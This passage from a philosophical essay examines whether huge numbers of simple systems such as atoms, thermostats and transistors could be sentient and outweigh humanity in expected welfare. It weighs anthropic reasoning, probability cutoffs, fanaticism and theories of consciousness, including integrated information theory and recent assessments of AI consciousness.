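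The reasoning has a far greater effect when applied to atoms. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that only humans are subjects of experience and that 10^80 hydrogen atoms are subjects too. On the second hypothesis, the chance of being one of the 10^10 humans is 10^-70. If we started with a credence of one in a million in that hypothesis, discovering that we are human would lower it to about 10^-76. Even if each atom would have as much welfare as a human, all of them together would then count for only as much as 10^80 × 10^-76 = 10,000 people. The number of atoms cancels out because the chance of being human falls in proportion as that number rises. The same reasoning has little effect on a credence in thermostat sentience, because even if five billion thermostats were subjects, two subjects in three would still be human.

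One might object that an atom, if it had any experience, would have far less than a person. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) considers drawing a random portion of all experience instead of a random individual, which makes it less surprising to be human in a world full of simpler conscious animals. If an atom has 10^-35 of a human's experience, all the atoms together have as much experience as 10^45 people, and the chance of drawing a human's experience rises from 10^-70 to 10^-35. The credence in sentient atoms then falls only to about 10^-41. But if an atom's welfare is also 10^-35 of a human's, the atoms' expected welfare is 10^80 × 10^-41 × 10^-35 times a human's, which is again equivalent to 10,000 people.

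These results depend on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also makes a hypothesis more likely in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Sentient atoms would multiply that number by 10^70, which exactly offsets the 10^-70 chance of being human. The credence therefore returns to one in a million, and the swamping argument is unaffected. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* presents a third rule, under which we consider only how likely it is that someone with exactly our memories and experiences exists. That is equally likely whether or not atoms feel anything, so the credence again stays at one in a million.

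The self-sampling assumption also requires deciding which observers to include. Standish includes all conscious beings, but he acknowledges that one might include only those able to understand the argument. Atoms could not understand it, so being human would then be unsurprising even if atoms were conscious. He also allows that his paper may be about which beings to include rather than which are conscious.

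All of these rules have awkward results. The self-sampling assumption leads to the doomsday argument, according to which our place in history is evidence that the human population will probably collapse fairly soon. The self-indication assumption assigns higher probability to theories with enormous numbers of observers, even before anyone has looked for those observers.

### The chance of a mistake

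Uncertainty about the right rule greatly weakens the argument from being human. Suppose we are 99% confident in a rule that lowers the credence in sentient atoms from one in a million to 10^-76, and 1% confident in a rule that leaves it unchanged. The average credence is about 10^-8, so the evidence lowers it by a factor of only a hundred, rather than 10^70. If a sentient atom would have 10^-35 of a human's welfare, the atoms in the observable universe would still count for as much as 10^37 people.

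However, the chance of a mistake doesn't by itself set a minimum for the credence. If someone's argument that atoms feel nothing has a 1% chance of being flawed, atoms don't necessarily have a 1% chance of feeling something, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The minimum is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the credence that atoms are sentient if the argument is flawed. To bring the overall credence below 10^-35, the critic would need that second figure to be below 10^-33.

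A credence as low as 10^-33 can be reasonable. The chance that a well-shuffled pack of cards is in any particular order is about 10^-68, which we can calculate because there are about 10^68 equally likely orders. But the hypothesis that atoms are sentient has no comparable set of equally likely alternatives, so a critic who gives it a credence of 10^-33 has no similar calculation to support the number.

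## Ignoring sentience hypotheses below a set probability

A critic who cannot justify a credence as low as 10^-33 could keep a higher one and decline to act on it, much as people cross a road without thinking about falling trees. A probability threshold makes this a rule, which is to ignore any possibility below a set probability, however much would be at stake if it were true. With the threshold at one in 100,000, a one-in-a-million credence in sentient transistors would not affect anyone's choices, regardless of how many transistors there are.

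### How low the cutoff should be

Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long have argued that people should extend moral consideration to some AI systems by 2030. They assume that a system deserves some consideration if the evidence gives it at least a one-in-1,000 chance of being sentient or otherwise morally significant. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sebo said they chose this figure "semi-arbitrarily". He thinks any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, and they picked one much higher than they think is right so that sceptics could accept it. Sebo compared the case to drunk driving, which is wrong even if a trip has only a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone.

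The comparison suggests that we should consider risks of 0.1% or more. An opponent of the swamping argument also needs the claim that we may ignore risks below some level, which Sebo and Long leave open.

According to Sebo, philosophers who accept a cutoff tend to put it between one in 10,000 and one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The toy credence of one in a million for transistors is one hundredth of the highest cutoff, so it would be ignored there, but it is ten billion times the lowest, where it would count. Other philosophers reject any cutoff above zero, so they give some weight to everything that might be sentient, including thermostats. Sebo thinks he may often neglect the risks he poses to the microbes on his body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his basis for this unclear.

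Even a cutoff of 0.1% doesn't exclude particles for someone who takes panpsychism fairly seriously. The earlier guesses, which began with a 5% credence in panpsychism, put the chance that particles are sentient at 0.25%. A person with these credences would ignore transistors but worry about electrons. She could instead apply the cutoff to the chance that an action does harm. If moving a sentient electron has a 10% chance of hurting it, the chance that moving an electron does harm is 0.025%, and she can ignore it. But then whether she can ignore electrons depends on whether she applies the cutoff to the chance of sentience or the chance of harm.

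### Discounting small probabilities in general

Some philosophers have proposed a cutoff for all decisions, not just those about sentience. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he thinks, in some situations we would very probably end up poor and close to death for the sake of a long shot. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) trace the idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli and cite a 2014 paper by Smith as another recent defence.

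This rule has an advantage over assigning zero credence, because new evidence can still raise a person's credence in thermostat sentience above the cutoff. Until then, she acts as if thermostats could not be sentient. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that someone who excludes a possibility will not bet on it at any odds. Suppose a one-cent ticket pays a billion dollars if transistors are sentient. At a credence of one in a million, the ticket has an expected value of $1,000, but someone who excludes that possibility would refuse to buy it.

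A cutoff also makes small differences in credence enormously important. Suppose each of the 1.3 × 10^22 transistors manufactured up to 2018 would have a millionth of a person's welfare if sentient. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the transistors count for nothing at a credence of 0.0999% and the same as 13 trillion people at a credence of 0.1%, even though nobody can tell those two credences apart.

The result can also depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose there are 100 theories on which processors are sentient, at most one of which can be true, and each has a credence of 0.005%. Someone who checks each theory separately against a cutoff of 0.1% will ignore them all, but together they give processors a 0.5% chance of being sentient. If each of the 350 billion Arm chips would, if sentient, have a millionth of a person's welfare, checking the theories separately gives the chips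 no weight, while adding the credences first gives them the weight of 1,750 people. If the theories were about transistors instead, the two totals would be zero and about 65 trillion people.

The obvious fix is to apply the cutoff to the single claim that processors are sentient, but hypotheses can be grouped more broadly than that. The claim that something without a nervous system is sentient is at least as probable, and it covers bacteria, thermostats and atoms as well as processors. If this broader claim passes the cutoff, it is unclear whether the possible sentience of thermostats must then be considered too.

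Grouping the theories by whether they imply sentience also doesn't settle what to do if they differ on what makes processors suffer. Suppose each of 100 theories identifies a different cause, such as heat or interrupted tasks, and an operator can remove each cause with its own one-cent precaution. If she considers the precautions one by one, she will reject them all, because each guards against a risk of only 0.005%. That leaves a 0.5% risk, even though she would have paid a dollar for all the precautions as a package.

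Another common worry, that small risks add up over time, has less force for sentience. A driver who faces an independent 0.05% chance of a crash on every trip has a 63% chance of at least one crash over 2,000 trips. But if there is a 0.05% chance that all chips of one design are sentient, and otherwise none are, then 2,000 decisions about those chips still have no more than a 0.05% chance of harming a sentient chip.

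Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version of the rule, tail discounting. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to a combined probability equal to the cutoff, except to break ties. If the 100 theories imply different amounts of suffering, a person using a cutoff of 0.1% ignores roughly the twenty worst and counts the other eighty. Splitting a theory into ten variants doesn't change the result.

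However, under tail discounting, whether transistors matter can depend on the chance of an unrelated disaster. If the credence that transistors are sentient is one in a million, their suffering may fall within the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which the rule ignores. But if there is also a 0.2% chance of far greater suffering in a distant galaxy that nobody can affect, that suffering fills all of the worst 0.1%, and the suffering of transistors counts again.

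Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small probabilities, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts like those of fanaticism or produces circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with context doesn't avoid the problem. Circular preferences are dangerous because other people can exploit them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and would end up with A again and less money.

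### The case for accepting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of avoiding fanaticism, which they call recklessness, has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and she accepts. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she almost certainly dies that night. If every swap is an improvement, the last ticket must be better than the first by transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. We therefore have to accept the last ticket, refuse a swap that offers ten times as many years at almost the same probability, or give up transitivity.

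One could construct a similar series of populations, each ten times as large as the one before and a thousandth less likely to be sentient. Someone who always preferred to help the next population would end up with the priorities that the swamping argument recommends.

A person who ignores probabilities below 0.1% would accept the devil's first 6,904 swaps, which leave her with about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving the night. She would refuse the 6,905th, the first to take her chance below 0.1%, even though it would multiply the prize by ten and reduce that chance by only one part in a thousand. The rule therefore permits a reckless gamble, and nothing about the 6,905th swap itself explains why she should stop there.

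*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. Wilkinson's key claim is that if we reject fanaticism, our ranking of two options will sometimes depend on events our choices cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He argues that we will also often fail to rank options as we already know we would if we learned more. Yet if you are certain that you would prefer one charity to another whatever historians discovered about the ancient world, it seems you should prefer it now.

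Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with very plausible dominance principles, on which an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. It also implies that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is preferable to any guaranteed finite good. If vacuum fluctuations never stop and might suffer without limit, a fanatic would prioritize preventing that suffering over anything she could do for atoms, insects or people. Beckstead and Thomas find both fanaticism and its rejection implausible.

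A cutoff is also hard to adopt tentatively. Suppose someone is 99% confident that she should use one and 1% confident in fanaticism, and she averages the value of each option across the two views. The stakes can grow without limit on the fanatical view, so that view eventually determines her choice. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under such an approach, any credence in fanaticism makes a person a fanatic. To keep her cutoff, she needs another way to deal with uncertainty about values.

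### Requiring evidence instead of a number

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) uses two conditions on the evidence, rather than a numerical cutoff, to decide whether a system is a sentience candidate. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions, and must be rich enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

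In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. A system that is not a candidate may still be an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.

On one scale that British officials use, "realistic possibility" means a probability of 40% or more. Birch rejects that threshold as unwarranted, but he still requires positive evidence, because everything would qualify if it were enough that nobody can conclusively rule out sentience.

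Birch describes five positions on which brain mechanisms sentience requires. On the narrowest, only primates have them. On the broadest, a midbrain or another structure that does a similar job is enough. He thinks all five positions have enough support for us to take them seriously in practice, and that no broader position does. Adult insects are candidates for sentience because a part of their brain called the central complex may function like a midbrain. Nematodes are an investigation priority, and single-celled organisms are not candidates. By the same standard, a thermostat would not be a candidate, since it has nothing relevantly similar to a midbrain.

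Birch uses the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, to show how evidence can count against a theory. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normal cognitive abilities. This counts against locating consciousness by number of neurons alone, which would place it in the cerebellum, since the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex has 16 billion.

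Birch uses "biopsychism" to mean the view that all living things are sentient. He places it within what he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement, but considers it too speculative to guide policy. For example, he thinks courts are right not to hear biopsychist objections to removing organs from brain-dead donors whose other tissues are still alive. He also considers panpsychism reasonable, but not the claim that rocks feel pain, because evolution has tied pain closely to the needs of living organisms.

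Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that the boundary of Birch's zone is unclear. Some scientists interpret existing evidence as supporting sentience in plants and bacteria, so a generous standard would make both candidates. They ask why, if Birch calls these views speculative, he should not say the same of theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain. They describe biopsychism as outside his zone of reasonable disagreement, whereas he excludes it only from the narrower range of views that should guide policy. But that range also needs a boundary, so the objection applies equally to it.

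The philosopher Farhan Lakhany argues that Birch cannot guide action while remaining neutral about the nature of consciousness. Birch's criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms by requiring scientific evidence that biopsychists, who think all living things are conscious, consider irrelevant. Insisting on that evidence means taking a side against biopsychism, but under a broader standard all life would qualify and the framework would give no guidance.

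Lakhany's criticism also applies to particles, because a panpsychist doesn't expect an electron's sentience to show up in anatomy or learning. But a requirement of evidence can be useful without being neutral. To apply a numerical cutoff to thermostats, we would have to guess a credence. If we require evidence instead, we can point to something that separates a thermostat from an animal. Hermit crabs, for example, seem to weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. A thermostat responds to only one quantity, so it has nothing to trade off. Such evidence is far from conclusive, because a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against its control of the board, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out.

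The requirement also avoids the problem of the 100 theories about processors. If none of them has any evidence in its favour, it makes no difference whether we consider them separately or together. But we then ignore a 0.5% chance of sentience, which many people would consider too high to ignore. Birch replies to such worries that there are so many improbable theories, with such different practical implications, that they would derail any discussion. That is a good reason to keep them off the agenda of a public meeting, but a weaker reason for one person to ignore them when deciding what matters most, and a fanatic would reject it.

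Birch's second condition does more to exclude particles than the 0.1% cutoff does. Someone who gives electrons a one-in-400 chance of being sentient puts them above the cutoff, but still has no evidence about what would harm an electron or how to protect it, so electrons are not candidates. Insects pass both tests, and 10^19 of them could still outweigh humanity if their welfare can be summed.

Advanced AI systems are harder to assess. Birch warns that a system or its designers may learn which behaviours people treat as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason, so he would discount any sign that may have arisen this way. He recommends looking at how the system works. He would regard a system as a candidate for sentience if it had learned to recreate something like a global workspace that nobody had built in. A thermostat has no such mechanism, but Tomasik's robot has a crude version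 by design, because it broadcasts its most unusual sensor reading to the rest of its program. Birch acknowledges that global workspace theory does not specify how widely a system must broadcast information to be conscious. Requiring evidence therefore separates thermostats from insects much more clearly than it separates simple programs from advanced AI.

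## Kinds of organisation that would rule out thermostats and processors

Birch's requirement of evidence is meant for people who don't know what sentience depends on. A structural criterion is a claim about what sentience depends on. If the criterion is right, anything that lacks the required organisation feels nothing, however many such things there are. Most proposed criteria come from general theories of consciousness, and few deal with pleasure and pain. But a system with no experiences has no painful ones, so a theory that implies thermostats aren't conscious also implies they aren't sentient.

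### What the theories require

Global workspace theory requires that specialised processes compete and that the winner is broadcast, as in Tomasik's sensor robot. A thermostat has only one signal, so it has no such competition. In the human brain, according to Dehaene and Changeux (2011), neurons with long fibres do the broadcasting, and they are densest in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate areas of the cortex.

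According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A person's brain can process a word flashed on a screen without the person consciously seeing it. Higher-order theorists would say this happens because nothing in the brain represents the word as seen. A thermostat registers the temperature, but no part of it represents that it is doing so.

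The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness requires signals to travel back from later stages of perception to earlier ones. A thermostat's only feedback loop runs through the air in the room. Processors contain many loops, because a common type of memory cell stores a bit using two gates that each feed their output to the other.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness. It is an open-ended ability to learn, including about new combinations of stimuli. According to Roelofs and Kuske's summary, vertebrates, arthropods, octopuses and their relatives supposedly have this ability, while sponges, jellyfish and nematodes do not. Because it is only a marker, a system that lacks it is a worse candidate for consciousness but not strictly an impossible one.

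Other theorists think that only living things, or things very like them, can be conscious, because consciousness depends on a system working to keep itself in existence. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes a version of this view in which a conscious machine would have to organise and maintain itself while continually predicting its surroundings. On this view a thermostat would not be conscious, because it regulates the temperature of a room but does nothing to preserve itself.

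The table applies these criteria and integrated information theory, which is explained at more length below, to the main examples. "Loosely" means that the answer depends on how strictly one reads the criterion.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Processor | Two-button learner | Electron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No | Loosely: components take turns sending data over shared wires | No: one estimate wins, but only the choice of button uses it | No |
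| Higher-order representation | No | Loosely: it keeps a record of whether its last result was zero | Loosely: its error signal measures how wrong its own estimate was | No |
| Recurrent processing | Only through the room | Loosely: its memory cells are loops | Loosely: each new estimate depends on the old one | No |
| Unlimited associative learning | No | No | No: it can learn about two buttons and nothing else | No |
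| Integrated information | Not as a whole | Not as a whole, but perhaps in small parts | Depends on the hardware | Possibly |
| Living self-maintenance | No | No | No | No: it lasts without any upkeep |

Thermostats do badly on every row, and electrons do badly on all but one. A panpsychist could accept any of these criteria as a rule about which larger things are conscious and still believe that electrons are conscious. The criteria also differ in what they include. Requiring life excludes every machine but includes 10^30 bacteria, while requiring open-ended learning excludes bacteria and nematodes but includes insects.

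### A workspace in six lines

The entries marked "loosely" point to a general difficulty. The following program, for an imaginary household controller, is a toy workspace:

```
signals = {"heat": 0.2, "smoke": 0.9, "damp": 0.4}
winner = max(signals, key=signals.get)
for module in (fan, alarm, memory):
    module.receive(winner)
signals[winner] += 0.1
report = "now detecting " + winner
```

The first line holds the strengths of three signals. The second makes them compete by picking the strongest, which is smoke, and the third and fourth broadcast the result to a fan, an alarm and a memory, each of which can use it differently. If the program then repeats from the second line, the fifth line makes it recurrent by giving the winner an advantage in the next round. The sixth line stores a description of what the program is detecting, which is a crude higher-order representation. The six lines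 therefore meet three of the criteria, at least as loosely stated, but hardly anyone would think the program is conscious.

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that, for each of the leading models of consciousness, there is a very small neural network that has the features the model requires and yet seems to have no consciousness. Two neurons that excite each other are a recurrent system. Seven neurons can learn and hold a memory when three compete, three supply their input, and one controls how closely an input must match what the network has learned. The thermostat is an awkward example for theorists who tie perception to a closed loop between sensing and acting, because engineers model it as a loop between a sensor and a switch.

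Herzog and his colleagues considered several additional requirements and found each too easy to meet. One was a large number of neurons, but ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours, seem no better a candidate than three. Another was attention, which a second small group of neurons can supply by biasing the first. Requiring cognition wouldn't exclude a pocket calculator, which finds the square root of 2 better than most people. Even a network of nine neurons, arranged in three tight clusters with weak links between them, can score highly on a mathematical measure of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998.

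In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) later made the small network argument one of four tests and applied them to 13 theories. They found that theorists who avoid this argument often face another, called the other systems argument. For example, if "higher-order thought" means any computation in two stages, then every two-stage program is conscious. If it means human thinking, we can no longer use the theory to tell which other systems think. Doerig and his colleagues suspect that several theories can avoid either problem only by running into the other.

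The first problem is more serious for the swamping argument. If a theory is so precise and abstract that six lines of code satisfy it, it excludes much less than its supporters intended. Vagueness matters less here, because a theory that is vague about octopuses can still clearly exclude thermostats.

### Replies to the small network argument

One reply is to accept the result. According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme has suggested that each small recurrent network has a minute amount of consciousness. They ask how many minds there would be if someone connected two such networks of three neurons each. There might be one, still two, or a new one for every loop in the combined network, and the theory gives no way to choose between these answers. Anyone who accepts the result also can't use recurrence to exclude processors, and has to accept that a vast number of tiny subjects exist.

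Most workspace theorists reject consciousness in tiny networks. In 2017, Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider described the kinds of computation that go with consciousness in people. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* notes that they took no position on whether a machine that performed these computations would be conscious. On such a view, the six-line program may be missing something that nobody has yet identified. Doerig and colleagues answer that the missing ingredient might explain more about consciousness than the workspace does. They add that the immune system also has something like a workspace with broadcasting.

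Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, give the most detailed reply. The version of the theory they defend requires a mechanism that does three things: distinguish sensory activity with an outside source from activity the brain generates itself, as in imagination; distinguish meaningful signals from noise; and pass the results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. A few connected nodes cannot do this because they have no beliefs to inform. For David Rosenthal's older version of the theory, they argue that a higher-order thought needs concepts, which they doubt small networks have. Rosenthal (2020), in *Assessing criteria for theories*, has also objected to how Doerig and his colleagues treated his theory.

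The six-line program fails the first and third of Michel and Lau's tests. It has no imagination to confuse with perception, and nothing else in the program reads the line "now detecting smoke". A weakness of the reply is that "general" and "rational" come in degrees. A programmer could add a rule that labels some signals as simulated, and another that weighs two considerations before sounding the alarm, and at some point a defender of the theory would have to say how much is enough. But even if some systems between a smoke alarm and a person are borderline cases, that is no reason to think a smoke alarm is close to the border.

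The small network argument is also less useful to a defender of the swamping argument than it appears. Herzog and his colleagues argued that recurrence, attention and complexity are not *sufficient* for consciousness, but they did not deny that these are *necessary*. A critic who wants to exclude thermostats needs only a necessary condition that thermostats don't meet. If consciousness requires a workspace, for example, a single transistor is excluded, whether or not toy programs are.

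The simple systems that would still meet the criterion are programs that someone has to write and run, and there are too few of them to matter much. The AI chips of 2025 could run 10^13 simple learners. Even if each had a 1% chance of being sentient and a millionth of a person's welfare, together they would count the same as 100,000 people. A criterion that wrongly admitted every toy workspace but correctly excluded transistors and atoms would still defeat the main versions of the swamping argument.

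### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, a prominent theory that Tononi introduced in 2004, does allow systems of that size to be conscious. It starts from features that its supporters think every experience has, such as unity, and derives from them what a physical system must be like to have experiences. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ is zero if signals only pass forwards through the system and above zero if they can loop back. On this theory, where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Roelofs and Kuske give the example of a water molecule that is conscious in the air but loses its separate consciousness when it becomes part of a brain.

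An ordinary thermostat scores zero as a whole, because the strip moves the contact without being moved by it. But a very simple system can score above zero. In 2014 Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi described a "minimally conscious photodiode", which consists of a light detector and a second element that stores the detector's last state and feeds it back. In their view this pair has an experience. It would be nothing like our experience of light, because the device can only be in one state as opposed to another and cannot contrast light with colours, shapes or sounds.

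Scott Aaronson objected on his blog in the same year that the theory gives some very simple circuits an enormous Φ. The simplest example in his exchange with Tononi was a flat square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Its Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so the theory implies that a big enough grid would be more conscious than any human, even if it never computed anything interesting. Aaronson took this as a refutation. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, and argued that parts of the cortex that seem to support our experience of space are built much like grids.

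If welfare capacity rose with Φ, the grid would produce a different kind of swamping, in which one huge machine outweighed humanity. The theory does not entail this, because Φ measures the amount of consciousness, not whether any of it feels good or bad.

Ordinary computers are a more complicated case. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel writes that on this theory some current AI systems may already be slightly conscious. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues took a small network of on-off units that forms a single integrated whole, and designed a basic computer that simulates it exactly. By their calculation, the computer breaks up into many small units with very low Φ instead of forming a whole, whatever program it runs. On this view, a computer that simulated a human brain in full detail would have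 none of the person's experiences.

This exclusion doesn't give a critic what they want, because the theory rules out whole processors but counts many tiny parts of each one as subjects. Whole processors were never numerous enough to outweigh people, but their parts could be. Suppose one in a thousand of the 1.3 × 10^22 transistors made up to 2018 belongs to a memory cell in which two gates keep each other's state fixed, and that each such cell uses six transistors. That makes about 2 × 10^18 cells. If every cell is a subject, the break-even value is about 5 × 10^-9. Someone who gives the theory a 5% chance of being true, and a 1% chance that such cells have good or bad experiences if it is, has a credence of one in 2,000 that the cells are sentient. The cells would then match humanity if each had a hundred-thousandth of a person's welfare.

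A credence of one in 2,000 is 500 times the one in a million used in the toy case, so taking theories of consciousness seriously can raise the credence that simple systems are sentient as well as lower it. The question is then how much a subject with almost no Φ could have at stake. The theory's supporters would presumably put it far below a hundred-thousandth of what a person has at stake.

There are also doubts about the theory itself. Doerig and his colleagues argue that any network with loops can be "unfolded" into a larger one without loops that gives the same output for every input, yet Φ would be positive in the first and zero in the second. If experimenters have only behaviour and reports to go on, they could never show that the loops mattered. Supporters of the theory have published replies. The objection applies equally to Lamme's theory. Doerig and his colleagues also note that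 measures other than Φ fit the starting points of the theory behind Φ just as well and give very different results.

### Whether a rock could run the program

Workspace and higher-order theories are usually about computation, so they depend on there being a fact about which computations a physical thing performs. Hilary Putnam argued that there is no useful fact of this kind. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he set out to prove that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. An open system is exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity, and Putnam assumed that these prevent it from ever being in exactly the same total state twice.

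We can describe a rock as going through the same states as an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch the rock for four minutes and call its total physical state in each minute r1, r2, r3 and r4. We can define "A" for the rock as being in r1 or r3, and "B" as being in r2 or r4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. The same method works for any sequence of states, including the sequence a computer would go through while simulating a person in agony.

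If Putnam were right, no computational criterion would exclude anything. Every rock would have a workspace, higher-order thoughts and any other computational feature a theory required. As much welfare would be at stake in each rock as in a complete human mind, or in many, rather than a millionth as much.

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definitions fit only what the rock actually did in those four minutes. He argued that to implement a program, a system must also be one that *would have* done what the program specifies if its state or input had been different. Suppose each signal in the six-line program can take any of eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. There are then 11^3 = 1,331 possible inputs, and a computer running the program would pick a strongest signal for every one. Putnam matched the rock to only one run,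 and nothing about the rock determines what would have happened if the heat signal had been 1.

Chalmers saw that this condition was not quite enough, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with many settings could meet it for any automaton that takes no input. So he also required each component of a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. In the household controller, the strength of the smoke signal has its own place in memory, and changing that value changes what happens next. An ordinary rock has no parts that depend on one another in that way.

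The reply is convincing, and it means that structural criteria can refer to a definite property of a system. It removes rocks from the argument but leaves in processors and thermostats, because both respond correctly across all their possible inputs. Chalmers could therefore reject Putnam's theorem and still wonder what it is like to be a thermostat.

### What recent assessments give simple programs

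Since nobody knows which theory is right, some researchers now use many at once. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025) derive a list of properties from scientific theories, check whether an AI system has them and let the result inform their credence that it is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 report that drew 14 indicators from five families of theories. The team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators.

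The method does not produce a number for a thermostat or a two-button learner. A thermostat has essentially none of the 14 indicators. The learner arguably has one, because the 2023 list includes learning from feedback and choosing outputs in pursuit of goals. The team treats each indicator as making consciousness more likely, so having one of the 14 in its most trivial form should hardly raise anyone's estimate that the learner is conscious. The list also covers consciousness in general, while the swamping argument needs experiences that feel good or bad. A researcher named Campero drew up a separate list for those in 2024.

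*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), by Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, does give numbers. The model contains 13 "stances", which include scientific theories such as global workspace theory and looser ideas, such as that consciousness goes with seeming like a person in conversation. Experts, or for some systems the researchers, judge how likely a system is to have each of 206 observable properties. The model uses these judgements to estimate 20 broader features, such as attention or self-modelling, and then calculates a probability of consciousness from those features under each stance. Every system starts with a one in six probability of consciousness, which the researchers chose because it makes differences easy to see.

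Shiller and colleagues say that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every one of their stances. They deal with this by asking how often unconscious systems would also have a given feature. The presence of a feature that strongly supports consciousness multiplies the odds of consciousness by 6.7 if the feature is rare in unconscious systems, but by only 1.1 if it is very common in them. If we treat the crude broadcast in the six-line program as a very common feature, it would raise a credence of one in a million to 1.1 in a million. That small increase seems to describe the program better than either "conscious" or "not conscious".

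The four systems they assessed included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and used fixed scripts to turn them into questions. Their estimate of the probability that ELIZA was conscious fell from one in six to 0.6%. The estimates for the other three were 8% for language models of 2024, just under 50% for chickens and 85% for humans.

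The result for ELIZA is low, but it is 6,000 times the one in a million of the toy case, mostly because the starting probability was one in six. The researchers do not endorse that starting point, and they warn against reading the final figures as the actual chances. They do tentatively stand behind how far the evidence moves the figures. For ELIZA, the odds fell from 1:5 to about 1:166, a factor of about 33. (Their own table implies a factor of 20, which would leave ELIZA at about 1%.) Someone who started at one in a million would end at about 3 × 10^-8.

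If the same evidence applied to transistors, for which the case for sentience is even weaker than for ELIZA, their moral weight under the toy guesses would fall from that of 13 billion people to that of about 390 million, and humanity would outweigh them. For atoms, the credence may have to fall by dozens of orders of magnitude before humanity outweighs them, so a factor of 33 makes no difference.

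The model averages the stances, which also limits how low a result can go, because one lenient stance can raise the total. ELIZA's highest score was 3%, on a version of recurrent processing theory that counts any processing loop, whether or not it is involved in perception. With equal weights, that stance alone contributes 0.03 ÷ 13, or about 0.0023, which is more than a third of ELIZA's total. The 13 stances do not include panpsychism, which would be more lenient still, but the researchers list it among the views they may add. They also considered reserving some probability for a theory nobody has thought of yet, but decided against it because they could not say what such a theory would predict.

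### The last one per cent

Suppose someone is 99% confident that sentience requires a demanding kind of workspace, which transistors lack. Her credence that transistors are sentient could still be as high as 1%. If each sentient transistor would have a millionth of a person's welfare, a credence of about 8 × 10^-7 is enough for transistors to match humanity in expected welfare. To stay below that threshold, she must also think that, if she is wrong about the workspace, the chance that transistors are sentient is below about one in 12,500.

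She could reasonably think so. If workspace theory is false, the truth may well be another theory in the table, and nearly all of those rule out a single transistor, which has no loop, represents nothing about itself, learns nothing and does not keep itself alive. Because the theories largely agree on this, she doesn't need to know which one is right. Her remaining credence that a transistor is conscious would come mostly from panpsychism and from theories that nobody has stated. For small loops of gates, she would also have to count integrated information theory, and anyone who gives that theory even a 1% chance will find it hard to keep their credence that such loops are conscious below one in 12,500.

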